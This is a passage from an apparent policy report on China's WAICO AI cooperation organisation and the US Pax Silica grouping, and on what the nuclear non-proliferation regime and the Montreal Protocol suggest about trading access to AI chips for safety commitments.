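Six of the 37 countries appear in the table, and WAICO adds to their existing connections. Kenya has the widest range, having signed both summit texts and joined both the network of safety institutes and WAICO. The other 31 took part in none of the four. Some, such as Cambodia and Kazakhstan, signed the broader Paris declaration of 2025, and nearly all have a vote at the United Nations. But most were not in the smaller groups where governments discussed advanced AI in detail, so China did not have to draw them away from those groups.

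The best argument for WAICO is probably that it gives countries such as Lesotho and Togo a seat on equal terms, at least formally. These countries have very little influence on how OECD members or the safety institutes think about AI. WAICO's membership is also a reason to be cautious about calling it a Chinese bloc, because Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa have their own views on technology policy and do not habitually follow Beijing on everything.

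Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing and supported the new organisation. He called it a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative on AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), and said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". His support carries some weight, but he had good reason to be friendly, because China had backed his scientific panel against American opposition and promised that WAICO would help the United Nations play a better role.

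That promise will be hard to keep, because WAICO is independent of the United Nations and answers to its own Council. It could carry out projects that the UN has agreed on but cannot pay for, or it could compete with the UN's own AI dialogue for the attention of the same few officials in small ministries. Some of its members also don't want it limited to a supporting role. Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, the president of Kazakhstan, said in Shanghai that it could become a leading institution shaping the future of AI worldwide.

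Chinese supporters do not present WAICO as a reason to stop working with Americans. The Zhongjiao institute harshly criticizes American policy but still considers cooperation feasible on the risk that models could help someone make biological weapons, on cross-border crime and on technical standards. The Tsinghua podcast gave one segment to whether Americans would see WAICO as a geopolitical tool or a public good, and another to how the two countries might cooperate within it.

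### WAICO and Pax Silica

The United States has its own AI grouping, Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025. Its members sign a declaration promising to cooperate on the supply chain behind AI, from minerals and energy to chip factories and data centres. They also want to depend less on suppliers who could use that dependence to pressure them. China refines most of the world's supply of several minerals that chipmakers need, so it is the obvious concern. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea were among the early signatories, and India joined in February 2026. None of these countries is on SESEC's list of WAICO members.

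Li Qiang proposed WAICO almost five months before Pax Silica existed, so it cannot have begun as Beijing's answer to the American project, even though the two have very different memberships. Pax Silica may have encouraged China to hurry in the first half of 2026, or helped it recruit countries that Washington had not invited, but there is little direct evidence of either. China Policy's summary of the Zhongjiao institute's complaints about exclusive American groups gives as examples the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, which drew up voluntary guidelines for AI developers, and a trade and technology council with the European Union.

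The two groupings also serve different purposes. Pax Silica mainly recruits countries that contribute to making chips or building data centres, or that can pay for them. This makes it closer to a supplier club, although signing its declaration does not commit a member to any particular licensing rule. WAICO has mostly recruited countries that want to use AI but make few of its components. A state could have good reasons to join both, but a government concerned mainly about dangerous AI would gain little from either, because Pax Silica aims to secure supplies and WAICO aims to spread the use of AI.

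### Whether chip denial produced it

The best evidence that the export controls led to WAICO is the speech in which Li Qiang proposed it. Reuters reported that he listed a shortage of AI chips among the obstacles to AI and warned that the technology could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. A few days later Xu (2025), a commentator for the state broadcaster CGTN, described the proposal as a response to "deepening fractures across the global technology landscape". China Policy also discusses the founding alongside tighter American controls on chips and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Beijing regards these controls as an attempt to preserve technological hegemony.

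The timing only partly fits this account, because none of the main steps directly followed a new restriction. Li made his proposal in the same month that Washington promised to let Nvidia sell the H20 in China again. When the 29 countries signed, approved Chinese companies could buy the much more powerful H200. China ratified the agreement ten days before the US Commerce Department announced its rule on renting compute. However, officials in Beijing may well have developed the proposal between April and July 2025, while H20 sales were blocked, and nearly three years of controls would matter more to them than a few weeks of relief.

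China's own explanations usually start with the needs of developing countries rather than its exclusion from compute. In June 2026, CGTN (2026) presented the organisation as a step to practise multilateralism and a response to developing countries' calls to close the digital divide. After the ratification, the state newspaper Economic Daily pointed to the "seriously inadequate" representation of developing countries in AI governance. Such statements are partly advertising, but they are also consistent with China's long-standing desire for a larger say in international rules and recognition as a leader of the developing world.

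China has pursued those aims in fields where nobody was denying it technology. In May 2025, two months before Li's speech, it and 32 other countries signed a convention creating an organisation for international mediation in Hong Kong. SESEC pairs WAICO with the World Data Organization in Beijing. The Belt and Road dates from 2013, nine years before the first broad chip controls. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded in the mid-2010s, is an even larger precedent. The 2023 AI initiative is weaker evidence, because China launched it a year after those controls and used it to object to them.

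If chip controls helped WAICO, they may have done so by making other countries more willing to join. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have limited how many advanced chips most of the world could buy. It exempted 18 close American partners, none of which is among the 37 countries on SESEC's list. The Trump administration abandoned the rule two months before Li spoke, but by then Indonesian and Brazilian officials had seen that their countries were not exempt. The lack of overlap between the two lists is limited evidence that the rule mattered, since close American allies were unlikely to join a new Chinese organisation anyway.

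Sputnik, reporting Russia's acceptance, named wider access to AI technology and services as one of WAICO's purposes. Access has since become more urgent for Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia, WAICO members that are newly covered by the American licensing rule of 19 November. Their membership was probably not the reason, since the rule also newly covers Singapore and Thailand, which are not on SESEC's list. But if the three governments now ask the Council to arrange computing power for members, chip denial will have influenced WAICO's work more clearly than it influenced the decision to found the organization.

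## China and India outside the nuclear regime

AI diplomacy is too recent to show how a country responds when others withhold a technology from it for decades, but nuclear diplomacy has a long enough history to show this. China had lost its foreign source of nuclear technology by 1960 but still built a bomb. It denounced the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for years before joining in 1992. India lost most of its nuclear suppliers after a test in 1974. It has never joined the treaty, but since 2008 it has followed many of the regime's rules in return for foreign uranium and reactors. Both countries kept their weapons but came to accept rules they had once rejected, partly to gain access to technology.

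### The treaty and the supplier club

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968, defines a "nuclear-weapon State" as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, according to the text published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). Five countries qualify: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China.

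Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept safeguards, which are inspections and record checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), on all its peaceful nuclear activities. In return, it keeps the right to civilian nuclear energy and can take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. The five weapon states promise not to help anyone else acquire nuclear weapons, and all members promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty sets no deadline for disarming, so the five can keep their weapons in the meantime, and it does not require them to admit inspectors.

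The treaty originally left outsiders in a fairly good position. A member could sell a reactor to a country that had not joined, as long as inspectors monitored that reactor and its fuel. The buyer could keep its other nuclear facilities closed to inspection. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which seven countries formed after India's 1974 nuclear test, gradually closed this gap. Its members agree on which nuclear goods need safeguards and when to refuse a sale. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can keep a new member out. Since 1992 the group has required "full-scope" safeguards: a buyer without recognised weapon-state status must open all its nuclear facilities to inspectors to import important nuclear goods. The guidelines are not legally binding, and each government applies them through its own export controls.

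### China's bomb and its quarrel with the treaty

In 1957 the Soviet Union agreed to help China with nuclear technology and promised it a sample bomb. It broke that promise in June 1959, citing nuclear test-ban talks with the United States and Britain, and withdrew its advisers from China the next year. Chinese leaders named their bomb project 596, after the year and month of the Soviet refusal. China tested its first device in October 1964. The loss of Soviet help probably delayed the bomb, but Soviet specialists had already trained Chinese scientists and helped start the main plants.

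The episode also gave Beijing grounds to distrust arms control, because its Soviet ally had cut off nuclear technology partly to ease an agreement with the United States, China's main enemy. China refused to sign the 1963 treaty that banned all but underground nuclear tests. It attacked the NPT as a discriminatory treaty meant to preserve the two superpowers' monopoly. The People's Republic did not hold China's seat at the United Nations until 1971 and took no part in drafting the NPT.

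The treaty's terms favoured China. The cut-off date gave it the same status as the United States and let it keep its arsenal, but Beijing still stayed out for 24 years. Favourable terms were evidently not enough while China's leaders rejected the whole arrangement. They also objected to more than a lack of access. Mao's government presented itself as a champion of countries dominated by the superpowers, and it would have found it awkward to join a treaty that gave five states special privileges.

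### What China exported while it stayed outside

According to the Congressional Research Service's *China* (2026), China did not oppose the spread of nuclear weapons to new states in the 1960s and 1970s, though it had few nuclear exports at the time. Its nuclear exports grew after 1979, when the government found it could not pay for its modernisation plans and told its ministries to sell surplus goods abroad. A 1983 American intelligence estimate concluded that China had been exporting nuclear materials without safeguards since 1981, "mainly to earn hard currency".

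The most serious consequence was in Pakistan. China helped Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s and 1990s and sold the country missiles. It also cooperated with Iran on nuclear technology and sold missiles to Iran and Saudi Arabia. In 1985, members of the US Congress complained that China had also sent nuclear supplies to Argentina and South Africa without safeguards. Pakistan tested its own weapons in 1998, and a network run by A. Q. Khan, one of its leading nuclear scientists, sold technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. China had helped to build the programme from which Khan sold, though it did not control his network.

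China's absence from the treaty only partly explains this. Beijing had a strategic reason to arm Pakistan, because both countries regarded India as a rival, and it might have done so even as a member. In 1995, three years after joining, China reportedly sold Pakistan specialised magnets for a facility that IAEA inspectors could not visit. According to an earlier Congressional Research Service report, some of China's transfers may have violated the treaty, but the Clinton administration decided the magnet sale did not warrant sanctions. China's absence meant that other governments had no agreed rule to hold it to, so they had to obtain promises from Beijing separately, country by country and sometimes item by item.

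### An agreement that waited thirteen years

American companies cannot sell reactors or nuclear fuel to a country until it has a cooperation agreement with the United States. The United States began negotiating one with China in 1981 and used the agreement to ask for changes in Chinese exports. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2015) shows that this worked slowly.

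In January 1983, American negotiators linked the sale of reactors to reports about China's dealings with Pakistan. China applied to join the IAEA that September and became a member on 1 January 1984. The same month, Premier Zhao Ziyang declared that China did not help other countries to develop nuclear weapons. Officials initialled the nuclear cooperation agreement during President Reagan's visit to Beijing in April. But Senator Alan Cranston then reported that Chinese technicians were at a suspected weapons facility in Pakistan, and the two governments did not sign it until July 1985.

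China still opposed the NPT then. According to Kenneth Adelman, who ran the US arms control agency, it also "adamantly refused" to let the IAEA inspect nuclear goods bought from America. The two sides settled for exchanges of information and visits by American officials. China's promises about its own exports were largely oral. Representative Edward Markey told Congress that the American negotiator had written down his own understanding of Chinese policy, and that Chinese officials had reportedly nodded but not signed it.

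Congress allowed the agreement to take effect but blocked exports until the president made a certification. He had to certify that the arrangements for checking peaceful use were effective, that China had explained its non-proliferation policy in more detail, and that a clause promising to consider Chinese requests favourably did not oblige the United States to approve them. Neither Reagan nor his successor, George H. W. Bush, did so. After the Chinese army killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989, Congress suspended nuclear cooperation and added a demand for "clear and unequivocal assurances" that China was not helping any other country acquire nuclear weapons.

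The breakthrough came when both governments wanted a successful summit. Facing possible sanctions over the magnets, China promised in May 1996 not to assist any nuclear facility that lacked safeguards. It issued export regulations in September 1997, and on 16 October it joined the Zangger Committee, a group of NPT members that lists nuclear goods requiring safeguards. It also promised in a confidential letter to start no new nuclear projects in Iran. When Jiang Zemin visited Washington later that month, President Clinton announced that he intended to go ahead with the agreement. He signed the certifications in January 1998, and the agreement came into operation that March, almost 13 years after the two countries signed it.

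The nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States is the clearest case of conditional access in China's nuclear history. Washington named the conditions, and China met several of them in the weeks before it was granted access. But Beijing may have wanted better relations with the United States more than it wanted the nuclear technology. Gill and Medeiros report in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* that Chinese officials told them leaders had cancelled two deals with Iran mainly to improve those relations. China's nuclear industry had not campaigned hard for the agreement, because it could already buy from Russia, France and Canada. American companies were more eager, since they hoped to compete in a Chinese market worth as much as $50 billion.

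The United States continued to use access to nuclear technology as leverage over China after 1998. By 2000 the US Energy Department was holding up 16 applications to export nuclear technology because the two governments disagreed about how China should promise not to pass it on, a dispute they settled in 2003. The Bush administration backed China's entry to the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, and in 2007 the American firm Westinghouse sold China four reactors for $8 billion, with the technology to build more. Each step gave China some reason to keep its earlier promises. In 2018, however, the United States tightened its rules on nuclear exports to China, so good standing in the regime did not guarantee continued supply.

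China's entry into the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004 also left room for argument about its earlier commitments. The group's guidelines bar new reactor sales to Pakistan, which does not have full-scope safeguards. China has built or is building five reactors there, at Chashma, and the Congressional Research Service reports that Washington accepts only the first two, whose contracts predate China's entry. A state that joins late can keep its existing deals and dispute how far the exemption for them extends.

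### Sanctions and promises on missiles

Missiles were a harder case, because Washington mostly offered to lift penalties it had imposed itself. In October 1987 the Reagan administration stopped easing its limits on technology sales to China after Chinese anti-ship missiles reached Iran. China privately promised to end the exports, and by March 1988 the administration had lifted the freeze. But Gill and Medeiros recount that China kept helping Iran make and improve its own missiles.

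The same thing happened with longer-range missiles. Seven industrial democracies had founded the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987 to limit exports of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. In 1991, the United States sent six senior officials to Beijing to discuss Chinese missile sales. China promised in late 1991 and early 1992 to follow the regime's guidelines in return for an end to American sanctions. Gill and Medeiros think this made it much harder for China to export complete missiles of the types that most worried the United States. But China accepted only the original guidelines, not the detailed list of parts and equipment. Chinese companies could therefore supply components, production equipment and advice while their government said it was keeping its promise.

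The United States imposed sanctions again in 1993 over missile parts for Pakistan, and lifted them after China made a new promise in 1994. China published a list of controlled missile technology in 2002 and applied to join the regime in 2004. The members, who decide by consensus, did not admit it, largely because the United States doubted that China was controlling its companies. China still says it follows the guidelines, so it has accepted a version of the rules without being a member.

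American reports say that the Chinese government no longer transfers complete missile systems, but that Chinese companies still supply foreign programmes. Washington sanctioned Chinese firms over missile goods for Iran or Pakistan in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, said Beijing had never tried hard enough to stop such trade, and that after 20 years "it becomes a choice". Admitting China to the missile regime in 2004 might have given it more reason to try, or might have let a poor enforcer veto the regime's decisions. The Suppliers Group accepted that risk when it admitted China the same year, and the Chashma dispute shows that the missile regime's members had grounds for caution.

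### Pressure or reputation

Scholars disagree about why China changed. In *Reluctant Restraint*, Evan Medeiros argues that US diplomacy played a "significant and enduring role" in persuading China that the spread of weapons was dangerous and in changing its behaviour. Alastair Iain Johnston, in *Social States*, puts more weight on contact with other governments. He describes three ways that taking part in institutions can change what a state does: its diplomats may copy others in an unfamiliar setting, give way because they want approval or fear embarrassment, or come to believe the arguments they hear.

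China's 1997 promises on Iran fit Medeiros's account better. China made them one after another before a summit, and they met conditions the United States had set. Little in that sequence needs to be explained by changing beliefs.

The ban on nuclear tests is better evidence for Johnston. Governments negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty from January 1994 to August 1996. China continued testing throughout, and after France's last test in January 1996 it was the only country still doing so. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, near China's test site, protested, and most developing countries wanted the treaty. China's military and weapons scientists had deep reservations, because the treaty would limit an arsenal that was much smaller and less advanced than America's. According to Gill and Medeiros, this was the first multilateral treaty in which China agreed to cap its own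 weapons under verifiable conditions. When China held its last announced test in July 1996, it said it was stopping partly in response to appeals from countries without nuclear weapons.

China also faced some material pressure. Japan had frozen its grants to China in protest at the tests and considered freezing its loans, which made up most of its aid. It did not freeze the loans, and talks on a new package worth about $5.3 billion began after China stopped testing. Reputation therefore seems to have been the more important influence, although the possibility of losing the loans may have helped. The result was also limited, since China signed the treaty but has not ratified it.

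China's entry to the NPT is harder to attribute to either explanation. Its leaders wanted to repair the country's image after the killings of 1989, and France had announced in 1991 that it would join, which would leave China as the only recognised weapon state outside the treaty. Premier Li Peng told the visiting Japanese prime minister in August 1991 that China had decided in principle to accede. Japan had only recently resumed lending to China, so Beijing was concerned with money as well as reputation. China also gave up less by joining than India would have, because China could keep its weapons.

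Medeiros and Johnston disagree partly because they study different cases. Medeiros examines exports to countries such as Pakistan and Iran, where Washington could impose penalties and offer rewards. Johnston mainly studies disarmament negotiations and regional security meetings, where governments had much less to trade. AI summits look more like Johnston's cases, while a "chips for safety" deal would look more like Medeiros's. A government can be open to social pressure in meetings while its companies keep selling whatever it allows.

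Participation also changed the Chinese bureaucracy. In 1997 the foreign ministry set up an arms control department, which grew while the government was cutting staff elsewhere. Treaties gave Chinese officials and scientists careers that depended on understanding the rules and talking to foreign colleagues. They did not always win internal arguments, but the weapons establishment now had to argue with them. China had joined the IAEA eight years before it joined the NPT, which probably helped create this group.

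China also accepted more rules despite its mistrust of the United States, at least where those rules restricted what it sold to others more than what it could build for itself. Medeiros (2001) described American missile defence as one of the central security disputes between the two countries, since Beijing feared that it would make China's small arsenal useless. China still tightened its missile export rules in 2002 and joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004.

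### India's long exclusion

India helped negotiate the NPT but refused to sign it. It had not tested a weapon by 1967, so it could join only by giving up the option of building one, while its neighbour China kept a nuclear arsenal. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device that it described as peaceful, using material from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The United States and Canada concluded that a country could turn civilian assistance to weapons, and they responded with the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

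Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India. The United States passed a law in 1978 that required full-scope safeguards for nuclear exports, and stopped supplying fuel to an American-built power station at Tarapur, near Mumbai. France took over the supply in the early 1980s and China provided some in the 1990s, which shows how incomplete the denial was. For most other equipment, though, India had to manage without foreign suppliers. Its engineers completed a second power reactor that Canada had left unfinished and built more on the same pattern, while Indian companies learned to make the parts.

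The substitution worked, but it left India with far less nuclear power than it had planned. India had less than 3,000 megawatts in 2000, against a target of 10,000. By 2008 its reactors were running at roughly half capacity because it could not mine enough uranium or import it. India's weapons programme needed far less uranium than its power stations did. Denial therefore hurt Indian electricity consumers more than it restrained the weapons programme, although the programme might have moved faster without the controls.

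Other states tried to pressure India directly during the test-ban talks. India blocked the treaty text in 1996, objecting that it did not commit the nuclear powers to disarm. Belgium then adopted the blocked draft as its own, and Australia took it to the UN General Assembly, which approved it by 158 votes to three. *Powerful nuclear norms trump tinkering with treaties*, an Australian commentary in The Strategist that is sympathetic to India's position, calls this a "procedural trick". The treaty could not take effect until 44 named countries, including India, had ratified it. India had proposed requiring any 65 ratifications instead, as in the treaty on chemical weapons.

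The attempt to make India's position untenable failed. India did not sign the test ban treaty, and in May 1998 it tested five devices. Pakistan followed weeks later. A new government that had long favoured testing had come to power in Delhi that March, so the pressure did not cause the tests by itself, but the treaty may have convinced Indian leaders that they had little time left to test. In *The Status of Norms Against Nuclear Testing*, George Bunn, who had helped negotiate the NPT for the United States, asked whether the worldwide pause in testing could survive. India and Pakistan soon announced pauses of their own, accepting part of what the treaty demanded without signing it.

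### The 2008 exception and the membership fight

The United States changed its policy in 2005, when President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to seek civilian nuclear trade. India promised to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones and to put 14 of its 22 existing and planned power reactors under permanent safeguards. The other eight could stay closed to inspectors. India also promised to continue its pause in nuclear testing, control its nuclear exports and not spread the technologies that can produce bomb material.

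All members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group had to approve an exception for India to the group's full-scope safeguards rule. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among those that resisted, but the group agreed on 6 September 2008, a day after India publicly repeated its promise not to resume nuclear testing. India then bought uranium from Kazakhstan, Russia and others, and its reactors ran much closer to capacity.

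Critics pointed out that imported fuel let India reserve more of its own uranium for weapons, and that the exception rewarded a country for staying outside the treaty. Supporters answered that India would not disarm anyway and that some inspections were better than none. Both sides' points are sound. India accepted more rules than before, but its strategic value helped it at least as much as its record of not exporting weapons technology. The United States is unlikely to have worked so hard to change the group's policy for a country it did not want as a partner against China.

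India applied for full membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016 but has not been admitted. China, already a member, led the opposition, arguing that the group needed common criteria for all countries outside the NPT, which would also have applied to Pakistan. In the same year, India joined the Missile Technology Control Regime, which has not admitted China.

| | China | India |
|---|---|---|
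| First nuclear test | 1964 | 1974 |
| NPT | Joined in 1992 as a recognised weapon state | Never joined |
| Inspections | Facilities that China chooses to list | Facilities that India designates as civilian |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Member since 2004 | Exception since 2008, application blocked |
| Missile regime | Applied in 2004, not admitted | Member since 2016 |

The main legal difference between China and India is the timing of their first nuclear tests. China tested before the treaty's cut-off, so it could join later on terms it would probably have demanded anyway. India tested seven years after the cut-off, and other countries could have given it the same status only by amending a treaty that nearly every state had joined. They found it easier to let India take part in nuclear trade without joining the treaty.

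China and India each accepted conditions on access only after securing their nuclear weapons, so neither had to choose between those weapons and the regime. The two cases show that conditional access can persuade a country to adopt export controls, accept some inspections and pause testing. They give little reason to think it would persuade a major power to give up a capability it considers essential.

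### Whether AI chips resemble nuclear material

Proposals for an AI version of the NPT usually start with control of chips. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which a new international agency would set safety standards for developing the most advanced AI and check whether countries enforced them. Only countries that passed could import the best AI chips in large numbers, but those that failed could qualify later by improving their rules.

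Belfield compares advanced AI chips to enriched uranium because both are scarce, expensive to make and hard to do without. He thinks chips are in some ways easier to control. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group covers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Governments could give every advanced chip an identity number and record its sales in a registry, starting with reports from only six companies. Auditors could later check the chips' locations against the registry.

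Chips also become outdated quickly, so a buyer cannot stockpile enough to stay at the frontier for long. This partly reduces the worry that China would take the chips and then break its promises, because suppliers could withhold newer chips and China would fall behind within a few years. A country that has produced bomb material, by contrast, can keep it for generations.

The nuclear comparison is weaker for inspections. Power-station fuel needs much more processing before anyone can use it in a bomb, so the IAEA can learn a lot by measuring material and watching a limited number of plants. But the same AI chips can train a model that designs medicines or one that breaks into computer networks. An inspector who counts them learns how much a country could compute but not what it computed. Belfield suggests technical checks that reveal whether chips are in use without exposing what they are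 computing. These checks would help to find secret training but would not show whether a declared model was safe.

Developers can also rent chips abroad, whereas a power station needs its uranium on site. Trained models are easy to copy, too. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast, McGuire worried that better methods would eventually let small downloadable models do dangerous things on an ordinary computer. Chip controls would then come too late to stop that capability, even if they still slowed the next one. Belfield concedes that his proposals would be much less compelling if progress stopped depending on ever more compute.

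McGuire also argued against Mallaby's proposal for a nuclear-style bargain by correctly pointing out that China joined the NPT only in 1992. But the nuclear record does not support his wider view that China needs no inducement, since Washington used reactor sales and sanctions relief to get China's promises on exports. Mallaby's comparison is also flawed, because the nuclear bargain applied to countries without recognised arsenals and China never had to accept it.

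Belfield expects his agency to begin with American allies and without China, citing the rivalry between the two countries, Chinese objections to the chip controls and fears of espionage. He accepts that the agreement could look as unfair as the NPT, but argues that it would be less hostile than the present controls because it would give China a way to regain access.

China's participation in shared AI safety norms would depend on the status it received. If the states that make the chips wrote the rules and China could only apply for certification, it would be in the position India was in before 2008. In 1985 China refused IAEA inspections of American nuclear goods it wanted to buy, and instead accepted visits arranged with the United States as one nuclear-weapon state to another. Because its AI laboratories are only months behind American ones, Beijing would probably insist that inspections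 cover American data centres as well as its own.

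## The ozone treaty, where access to technology was part of the bargain

China and India accepted some nuclear rules partly to get reactors and uranium, but neither gave up its weapons. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, eventually required more of its members, who had to stop making those chemicals almost entirely. China and India refused to join at first, but both did within five years, after richer countries agreed to pay for the change and help them get substitutes.

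### Why China and India stayed out

The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet radiation that would otherwise cause far more skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. British scientists reported severe losses over Antarctica in the mid-1980s. In September 1987 negotiators in Montreal agreed that industrialised countries would halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999.

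China and India had caused little of the damage to the ozone layer. *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger 2010) reports that industrialised countries had less than a quarter of the world's people but used 88 per cent of its CFCs. But demand for refrigerators was growing quickly in China and India, and by 1989 China had twelve CFC factories and India had four. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre 2000) cites an estimate that the two countries would account for a third of world CFC use by 2008. This growth in CFC use could have undone much of what other countries achieved.

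Substitutes for CFCs were another obstacle. DuPont, the largest American producer, had stopped looking for them in the early 1980s and started again only in 1986, when it expected international rules. Many of the new chemicals cost five to ten times as much as CFCs, and Western companies owned the technology.

Zhao and Ortolano interviewed officials for *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements* and learned that Chinese ministries had disagreed about whether to join the treaty. The chemical industry ministry feared that imported substitutes would close factories China had just built. The State Planning Commission thought the country lacked the money and skills to switch. The light industry ministry wanted to join because the treaty would otherwise shut Chinese refrigerators out of export markets. The ministries eventually agreed that China would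 not sign until the treaty provided financial and technical help.

India had similar worries about cost and dependence, and it also objected on principle. Its officials thought the countries that had caused the problem should solve it, and Indian critics of the treaty spoke of "green imperialism". Two-thirds of India's users of the chemicals were in small or informal businesses, which the government did not know how to find, let alone regulate.

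One of China's environmental officials said that if the ozone layer broke down, the Chinese would "suffer the most", but that the country would go on making the chemicals because the call for modernisation was irresistible. Beijing recognised the danger and still held out for payment, which weakens McGuire's argument that the United States need not offer China anything for avoiding AI disasters that China itself fears.

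### What the rich countries offered

The 1987 treaty already gave developing countries extra time. A developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the listed chemicals per person each year could meet each deadline ten years late, and its use could grow up to that level in the meantime. For China, with about 1.1 billion people, the ceiling was about 330,000 tonnes a year, more than a third of what the world produced annually in the early 1970s. These terms were generous, but they only postponed the cost of switching to substitutes.

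Governments agreed on much better terms in London in June 1990. They tightened the treaty so that industrialised countries would stop using CFCs by 2000 and developing countries by 2010. They also created the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing members' "agreed incremental costs", the extra expense of doing without the chemicals. A refrigerator maker could claim the cost of new equipment, retraining, and the patents and royalties on a substitute.

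The Fund started with $160 million for 1991 to 1993. According to the *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990), from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), members could add up to $80 million "when more countries become Parties". The clause did not name China or India, but they were understood to be the countries that mattered most. In a paper for the negotiators, UNEP had estimated that existing members would need around $120 million and that a longer list of countries, including India, China and Brazil, would need another $100 million to $120 million. Britain offered at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined.

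Developing countries also got a real say in how the Fund spends its money. They hold seven of the 14 seats on its executive committee. If the committee cannot reach consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds majority overall and a majority among both developing and developed countries, so neither group can outvote the other. A similar arrangement for AI would address much of Cai Cuihong's objection to rules that the United States defines alone.

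Members promised to take "every practicable step" to transfer the best substitutes quickly and "under fair and most favourable conditions". Governments could not easily promise more, because private companies held the patents. One developing country's representative complained in London that rich countries could pass laws against exporting harmful technology, yet these countries said they could not guarantee the transfer of harmless technology.

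Another clause strengthens the promise by stating that developing members' capacity to meet their obligations "will depend upon" the money and technology arriving. A country that cannot comply because this support has not arrived may notify the other members, who must then consider what to do and may not start non-compliance proceedings against it in the meantime. Conditional access usually lets the supplier cut off a buyer who breaks the rules, but this treaty also protects the buyer if the supplier fails to deliver.

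### The penalty for staying outside

Countries that stayed out faced trade restrictions. Members had to ban imports of CFCs from non-members by January 1990 and exports of CFCs to them by January 1993. They also had to draw up a list of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, and then ban imports of those products from non-members. They considered banning imports of goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as some electronics, but dropped the idea as impractical. Members also promised to discourage the export to non-members of technology for making or using CFCs.

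The treaty denied technology to countries outside it, but any of them could gain access by joining. China has no such option under the American chip controls.

In Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (2009), the economist Scott Barrett explains that outsiders believed the threat because they could see that members had a selfish reason to enforce the bans. If factories had moved to countries outside the treaty, members would have lost business and the ozone layer would have gained little.

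### How China and India joined

At the end of the London meeting, the Indian representative said that the original treaty had discriminated against developing countries but that the new text met many of their concerns. She and her Chinese counterpart promised to recommend it to their governments.

China deposited its accession with the United Nations on 14 June 1991, according to UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1991). The members met in Nairobi a few days later and raised the Fund to $200 million, the British government told Parliament (Hansard, 1991), so China's entry had released $40 million, half of the reserve. India, the most populous country still outside, joined in 1992.

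The payments grew as more countries joined and the work expanded. The Multilateral Fund had a budget of $510 million for 1994 to 1996, and Chinese enterprises have received more than $1 billion, over a third of the total, according to the environmental news site Dialogue Earth. In 2013 the Fund agreed to pay China up to $385 million more to end its production by 2030 of HCFCs, substitutes that also damage ozone (ACHR News' *Agreement Will Eliminate China's Production of HCFCs* (2013)).

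### What the money bought

China complied slowly at first. In 1996 its production of ozone-depleting chemicals was 94 per cent above its own voluntary target and its consumption was 65 per cent above. Zhao and Ortolano blame inexperienced officials, weak regulations and the environment agency's reluctance to share control of the money with local governments. After the agency involved local governments and China strengthened its policies, the country met the treaty's first binding limit, a freeze on CFCs in 1999.

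The payments also encouraged countries to build more factories, since they lost little by doing so if the Fund would eventually pay to close or convert them. In 1996 China asked for money to convert a plant making halons, which are used in fire extinguishers, while it was building other halon plants. The treaty's wording allowed this, but the executive committee refused this type of funding, as well as any funding for plants built after August 1995. DeSombre worried in 2000 that large developing countries would use their increased production to demand ever more compensation.

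The Fund gradually became better at tying payments to results. Under an approach that China first used for halons in 1998, the Fund agreed to a plan for a whole industry and paid for it year by year, provided that China met each year's reduction target. This limited how much money China could receive before breaking its promise. China could not fully rely on the donors, either. In 1994 the Fund was nearly $10 million short of what eligible projects needed, and Chinese officials feared that rich countries would stop paying if they lost interest. China nevertheless offered to wait for some of its money that year so that the Fund could pay other countries.

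### The CFC-11 emissions

A more serious breach came after 2010, the deadline for developing countries to end CFC production. Global emissions of CFC-11, which manufacturers had used to make insulating foam, should have kept falling. Instead they rose from 2012 to 2017, according to NOAA (2021), the American agency that monitors the atmosphere. Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported the problem in 2018. Other researchers then combined air measurements with wind models and traced about half of the increase to eastern China.

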